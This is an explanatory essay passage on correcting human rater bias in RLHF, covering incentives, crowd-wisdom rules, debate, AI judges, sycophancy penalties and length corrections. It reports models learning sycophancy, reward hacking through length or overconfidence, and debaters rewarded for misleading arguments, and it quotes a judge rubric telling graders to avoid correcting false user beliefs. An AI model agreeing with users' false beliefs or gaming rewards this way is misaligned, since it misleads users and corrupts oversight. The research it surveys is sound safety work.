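Higher pay might encourage her to try. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested how much extra effort helps with four well-known reasoning errors. They ran the experiment with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford bonuses worth more than a month's income.

- For base-rate neglect, participants estimated how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. About 1% of women her age have it, and the test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. The answer is about 8%, but people tend to give much higher figures.
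- For anchoring, participants saw an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Their estimates moved towards the number.
- In the Wason selection task, they chose which cards to turn over to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q".
- In the Cognitive Reflection Test, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, not 10.

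Participants first answered two questions without a bonus. They then answered two questions about a different error, with a randomly assigned bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for a correct answer. The median participant's monthly income was 12,000 shillings.

The small bonus had almost no effect on how long people spent on a question. The large one increased response times by about 40%, so people seemed to try harder. But it significantly improved performance on only one of six tasks, the Cognitive Reflection Test, by 0.2 standard deviations. The six tasks include an abstract and a more intuitive version of both base-rate neglect and the Wason task. With the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. The study was big enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. A group of 68 researchers and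 students had expected performance to improve by an average of 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people override a first impression but doesn't teach them how to solve a problem. Their participants were no more confident when the stakes were high, which suggests that they sensed this.

Extra effort could help more with rating AI answers than with these puzzles, because a rater with more time can look up a drug interaction, read the rest of a document or run a program. Someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result gains little from another two minutes. If a rater chose the longer answer because she was tired or in a hurry, her mistake resembles the one in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the large bonus did help, but if she lacks the medical knowledge to judge either answer, it is more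 like those in the other tasks.

Xing's attention model gives a rough estimate of how much extra effort could help. Suppose the correct answer is much better (q = 3) but shorter, and raters have the usual length bias. Assume, for illustration, that 40% more time means 40% more attention to quality. Raters who start with an attention factor of 0.1 would go from 23% correct to 25%. Raters who start at 0.4 would go from 43% to 54%, so the majority would now choose the correct answer. Extra effort would therefore improve accuracy most among raters who already notice a good part of the difference in quality.

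Money can't help if the task doesn't let evaluators put in more effort. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task were already using all the time they had. A developer in that position should first allow more time.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A developer can sometimes recover the correct answer without changing anyone's mind. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that researchers ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

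The question about Africa shows why this can work. Suppose 70% of people say Florida and expect 90% of others to agree. The other 30% know that the answer is Maine, but they also know that Florida is a common mistake and expect 80% of people to make it. The average prediction for Florida is then 87%, but only 70% say Florida. Maine is therefore more popular than predicted, and the rule chooses it. This happens because the people who know the answer can foresee the majority's mistake, while the majority has no reason to expect many votes for Maine.

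Prelec and colleagues show that their rule selects the best answer under reasonable assumptions about how people vote, and that choosing the most popular or most confident answer can fail under the same assumptions. PsyPost describes a yes-or-no question from their work where almost everyone expected others to say "yes", but far fewer did, so the rule selected "no". However, Kong and Schoenebeck cite an earlier comparison in which a similar rule did better than majority voting in some cases and worse in others.

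For ratings of AI answers, the result depends on whether the accurate minority knows that it is a minority. In the running example, 62% of raters are biased and choose the long wrong answer. Suppose they expect 70% of others to do the same. If the 38% who choose the correct answer expect 75% of people to choose the long one, the average prediction for the long answer is 72%. Its actual share, 62%, is lower, so the rule selects the correct answer. But if the 38% expect most people to agree with them and predict only 40% for the long answer, the average prediction falls to 59%. The actual share is now higher than predicted, so the rule selects the wrong answer. In this example, the rule corrects the majority only if the minority expects about half of all raters or more to choose the wrong answer.

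A rater who has spotted an invented quotation in a polished answer may well expect others to miss it, but one who preferred the shorter answer may not realize that most people disagree. The rule is therefore better suited to errors that a few raters can identify than to a bias that nobody notices.

Raters could also base their predictions on general experience. If they know that colleagues choose the longer answer 77% of the time and predict 77% for every pair, the rule gives the correct answer for every pair in the running example. This is the same comparison that made the payments by length work, and the developer could make it from the labels alone.

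The rule can go wrong when longer answers really are better. Suppose raters are unbiased and the longer answer is correct in 80% of pairs, usually with a lead of 1. They will choose the longer answer about 64% of the time. If the longer answer is correct in one close pair with a lead of only 0.3, about 57% will choose it. The rule would overturn that correct majority because it is smaller than the usual 64%.

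The rule also needs far more labels than most developers collect. In the example where the minority foresees the mistake, the predicted and actual shares for the long answer differ by about 10 percentage points. With 100 raters, the actual share has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is just large enough to detect. With five raters, the standard error is about 22 points, and the result would depend mostly on chance.

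## What reduces systematic errors, and how those corrections fail

When raters share a bias, a developer needs information that their votes don't contain. She can give it to the raters before they judge, use it to estimate how far their judgements are off, or use it to change the reward afterwards.

### Giving raters evidence

A rater who can't check an answer may judge it by its length or tone, so one remedy is to give her sources. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Crowdworkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from higher-quality raters. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by splitting each one into claims, searching the web and picking out quotations. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured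 its confidence as the share of valid runs that reached the most common verdict.

Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%.

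The researchers then varied how much of the AI's work raters saw on these hard sentences. Individual accuracy was 73.3% with search results and quotations, compared with 69.3% with no help. This evidence improved accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than those with no help, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A wrong AI verdict can also mislead every rater who sees it, and a majority vote can't remove errors they all share.

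Combining the AI's confident verdicts with a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence gave the best result, 91.3%. Part of the gain over 89.3% may come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from the study's first round and the assisted ones from a later round with many of the same people. In the last round, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. A developer who adopts an assistant therefore has to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones.

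Model-written critiques have a mixed record too. Jain and colleagues mention CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' answers. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

These experiments measured factual errors in single sentences, so they don't show that evidence weakens a preference for long answers. In Xing's attention model, evidence can make raters notice more of the quality gap, but it leaves the bias weight b unchanged. In the running example, even raters who pay full attention choose correctly only 38% of the time when the wrong answer is longer.

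More time doesn't always help either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared two ways of rating answers whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Scoring an answer with an expert-written rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, and choosing the better of two took 1.92. The quicker comparisons recovered the differences in quality more accurately, whether or not the annotators were experienced. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons could still contain a length bias.

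### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Unlike an ordinary rater, the judge gets objections from an opponent that is trying to win. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

In two experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which they hear from a single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the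 1970s. Participants chose between two statements, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

The debate group in the second experiment started lower, so it had more room to improve. Also, 57.6% is still not far above guessing. When participants answered a question about a related claim instead of the debated one, the improvement was smaller and not significant. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

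Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, showing raters two AI fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts. Raters did no better with the debate than with no help, and significantly worse than with search results and quotations. They could research the sentences online themselves, so the debate may have had less to add.

Debate can also expose judges to the tricks that mislead raters in ordinary comparisons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story and offered a bonus for naming the real culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or fix the reader's attention on early information. They applied each change to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side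 accusing an innocent suspect in others.

The changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If readers would otherwise have split evenly, this corresponds to a bias weight of about 0.35, close to the length skew of 0.4 in Human-155k. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually significant. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge and pushed none the other way, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. However, training a model to win debates would reward it for finding arguments like these.

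All this evidence comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using debate or similar methods to supervise advanced models in production.

### Replacing raters with tests or AI judges

Where software can check an answer, the developer may not need a rater. A unit test runs a program on a known input and compares its output with the correct one, and a proof checker verifies each step of a proof. Confident wording affects neither. The remaining errors come from what the test leaves out. Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model for passing the two simplest tests, and its programs barely became more correct.

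For most other tasks, the replacement is an AI judge, which may have biases of its own. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws and favoured specific, conventional-looking designs even when the flaw was in those features. Debate does not reliably make AI judges more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

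A judge's instructions can add a bias too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable-sounding values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that they expected to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the one for social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, they paired each value's rubric with one that prioritised its opposite.

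They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on rewards from a judge using each rubric. A separate grader measured how often the trained models wrongly agreed with users. After 1,000 training steps, the average rate was 39.88% with the rubrics that stressed the values and 36.93% with their opposites, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The average gap had grown steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

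This effect is modest, even though the test was designed to find one. A judge with a neutral rubric produced 37.89%, so stressing the values added only about two points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The experiment doesn't show how often developers write rubrics like these by accident, but it gives them a reason to test a judge on users' false claims before training on its scores.

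### Modelling the rater's bias

A developer who can't prevent a bias can try to measure and subtract it, using an estimate of b as the outside information. If matched pairs have shown that b = 1.5, she can fix b at that value in the formula for biased raters, σ(q + b d), and estimate only q. In the running example, this recovers a lead of 1 for the correct answer in both halves of the data.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much such a model of the rater matters. They simulated people with known goals and various biases, then had an algorithm infer the goals from moves in small artificial worlds and a driving simulator, not from preference labels. The standard approach assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but sometimes slip. When the simulated people had a systematic bias, this assumption could make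 the inferred goals less accurate than the algorithm's initial guess, made without any data on their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one, and the algorithm infers that she values the small reward almost as much as the larger one.

If the algorithm accounted for the bias, it could sometimes learn more from biased people than from rational ones. In the driving simulator, a driver who plans far ahead merges into traffic in much the same way whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver merges if she doesn't care about speed but tries to overtake if she does, so her behaviour reveals her goal. When the algorithm had to distinguish four possible goals, it learned almost nothing from drivers who planned seven steps ahead, but its uncertainty fell by half when they planned only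 three.

A known bias can make preference labels more informative in a similar way. Labels give the most information about the size of a lead when raters split almost evenly. If the correct answer leads by 3, unbiased raters choose it 95% of the time, so most labels are the same. Raters with a length bias of 1.5 agree less when the wrong answer is longer. Averaged over both halves of the data, a developer who knows the size of the bias would need about 44% fewer labels from these raters than from unbiased ones to measure the lead equally well. With a lead of 1, however, she would need about 29% more.

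In practice the developer will know b only approximately. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. In the running example, a developer who subtracts a bias of 1 instead of 1.5 finds the correct answer ahead by 0.5 when the wrong answer is longer and by 1.5 when the correct answer is longer. But if the true lead were below 0.5, the wrong answer would still come out ahead whenever it was longer.

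Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked when small errors in the model of the rater cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They first considered settings with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to steer. They proved that, for any dataset and any assumed model of people, people could behave slightly differently from the model in a way that makes the inferred reward badly wrong. The proof relies on behaviour that differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen naturally.

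Under a further condition, the average squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × (KL divergence between people's real behaviour and the assumed model).

The condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to changes in the reward. Hong and colleagues found the expected pattern in simulated worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft. For Lunar Lander, they built a model of human play from ten people's games, and the inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to the one built from those games.

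The bound also assumes that only one reward fits the behaviour best. Xu and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for comparisons when the length bias is unknown, so the developer needs matched pairs or reference labels before she can use the guarantee.

### When training increases sycophancy

A developer can also leave the labels alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out when this is necessary for sycophancy. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For a prompt with reward r and training strength β, the exact solution for RLHF changes the share of agreeing answers by

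Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the base model's answers and Z is the average of exp(βr). Sycophancy grows when this covariance is positive. Writing p for the base model's share of agreeing answers, the same change is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers.

The difference m₁ − m₀ determines the direction of the change. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), which is small when the base model rarely agrees with false beliefs. Suppose agreeing answers have a reward 0.5 higher than corrections and β = 4. A base model that agrees half the time will agree 88% of the time after training, but one that agrees 1% of the time will agree only about 7% of the time.

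When training is weak, only the average rewards matter, and sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have the higher average. When training is strong, a few very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.15. If the base model agrees half the time, training at strength β = 1 lowers this to 42%, but training at β = 4 raises it to 99%. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would miss the problem.

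The rewards come from raters, and only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can reveal whether raters favour agreement. When the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the sign of rater bias, their average log-odds of choosing agreement in such pairs, settles whether the average reward favours agreement. If the fit is imperfect, the average reward still favours agreement as long as rater bias is greater than

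ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities on these pairs, and δ is a limit such that all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, a rater bias above 0.22 is enough.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The model's answers may differ from those it would give without those instructions.

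They then tested whether these scores predict behaviour, using best-of-N selection. A model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. A larger N acts like stronger training, and the theory gives the change in the share of agreeing answers as

N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the proportion of the base model's answers that score no higher than the given one. As predicted, a larger N made answers more sycophantic on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the test was not simply repeating the original measurement.

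Best-of-N is also sensitive to rare high rewards. In the example with a few very high rewards, choosing the best of 4 answers lowers agreement from 50% to 15%, but choosing the best of 100 raises it to 92%.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt is

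λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)).

The penalty is zero if corrections already do at least as well as agreement. Otherwise it brings the share of agreeing answers back to the base model's level. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty gives the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, among all models that agree no more often than the base model. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This holds sycophancy down on average, but sycophancy may still rise on some prompts.

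The penalty keeps training from making the model worse, but it doesn't undo the raters' bias. Suppose the wrong answer in the running example agrees with the user, and b = 1.5 is a bias towards agreement. The learned reward then favours the wrong answer by 0.5. With β = 4 and a base model that gives each answer half the time, training without the penalty would reduce how often the model answers correctly to 12%. The formula gives λ = 0.5, which restores this to 50%. Training on unbiased labels would have raised it to 98%. Reaching 98% with the biased labels would take λ = 1.5, the full bias weight.

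The developer also has to know when the user's belief is false and when an answer agrees with it. Agreement can be difficult to detect, because an answer can agree by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. A detector that looks only for explicit agreement would miss this, and training could then replace open agreement with selective omission. The researchers did not test their penalty in training. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

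Changing who labels the answers might reduce the bias itself. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do the labelling. People who write a false belief into a prompt probably hold it, so they are likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Chatbot Arena's voters, who rate answers to their own messages, favoured agreement with invalid moral claims more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. No one has run a direct test, which would randomly assign the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts or to other raters.

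### How a length correction works

The simplest length correction subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each word or token. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* argues that a fixed rate is too crude. In its experiments, reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly among very long ones. A fixed rate that suits short answers would therefore penalise long ones too heavily.

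The method it proposes, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, then fits a small second model to predict the reward from length alone. It then trains the reward model further to predict raters' choices while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the second model's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the second one can detect any length bias that remains.

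On held-out labels, FiMi-RM became more accurate where raters had chosen the shorter answer and less accurate where they had chosen the longer one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, because raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The paper presents this as evidence that the model had stopped using length as a shortcut. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the model had lost a useful preference for information, and it's impossible to tell which happened using labels from the same raters.

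### When fixing one bias strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested what a length penalty does to a model's answers in training. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with a widely used reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
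| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Open trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were unrelated to correctness. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, didn't change, and measured sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without a penalty hadn't changed confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

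The paper calls this bias substitution. Training still pushes the model towards high rewards, and when length no longer raises the reward, another feature may. Caveats make an answer longer, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping caveats can both shorten an answer and raise its reward. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work through a question, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may be different with others.

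A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy in some settings. The researchers examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged to be at fault. After accounting for the model and the prompt, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty would favour them.

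### Why tests on existing answers miss this

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of existing answers. They may check that reward no longer rises with length and that the reward model still ranks the answers well. But training changes which answers the language model gives, and the test set may contain few answers like the new ones.

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 1 point for being correct, 1.5 points for being the longer of two answers and 1.5 points for being the more confident. A developer then removes the points for length. The table shows how two base models would respond if each initially gives its two answers equally often and β = 4.

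| The base model's two answers | Correct after training, original reward | Correct after training, no reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| A short correct answer and a long wrong one, equally confident | 12% | 98% |
| A long, hedged correct answer and a short, confident wrong one | 98% | 12% |

The same correction fixes one model but badly damages the other, because in the second model the reward for length had been offsetting the reward for confidence. Both cases use the same reward model and test set, so the developer cannot predict the result from any score on that test set.

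*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this. It constructs four base models that give identical results on every measurement of the existing answers, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. Yet after training with the corrected reward, two of the models improve and two get worse, and one model in each pair also picks up another bias.

The paper also retested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 over a whole set of answers. But best-of-N chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those a correlation often remained and was sometimes stronger than before. For one reward model, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

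A survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases found none with enough evidence to certify success, though some of the corrections may well work. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, according to the works themselves or to a retest. Another twelve showed that the trained model had improved but didn't report whether other biases had grown. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the quality of the trained model's answers.

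To find out, a developer has to look at new answers. She can train one copy of the model with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then give both the same prompts. Using each reward for best-of-N selection instead takes less compute. The paper recommends measuring correctness, length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two base models from different families.

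It also recommends reporting whether the correction changed the overall size of the rewards. Doubling every reward keeps the rankings the same but has the same effect as doubling β. At β = 4, a wrong answer with a lead of 0.5 would then go from 88% of the model's answers to 98%. Even a thorough test covers only the features that the developer measures, and training may have shifted to one that she didn't measure.

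### Matching the error to the remedy

A dataset may contain several kinds of error, and the order in which a developer corrects them matters. Correcting for random flips strengthens any shared bias that the flips had weakened, so the developer should look for a shared bias first.

| Likely error | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Majority vote, or a noise-corrected loss with a measured flip rate | Accuracy against reference labels improves both where the wrong answer is longer and where the correct one is |
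| Poisoned labels | Remove suspicious accounts, or filter with reference labels | Accuracy recovers on the targeted subject and doesn't fall elsewhere |
| Strategic misreports | Pay that doesn't reward copying colleagues, with spot checks against reference labels | Raters randomly assigned to different incentives give similar labels |
| Systematic errors that raters can recognise when they see the evidence | Sources, practice and enough time to use them | Assisted raters beat unassisted ones, and do no worse where the assistant is wrong |
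| Systematic errors that raters can't recognise | Automatic tests, or reference labels from experts who check the answers | The test or the experts reject wrong answers written to look convincing |
| A known bias towards a surface feature | Estimate b from matched pairs and subtract it, or penalise the feature in the reward | The trained model's own answers are more correct, with no rise in other biases |
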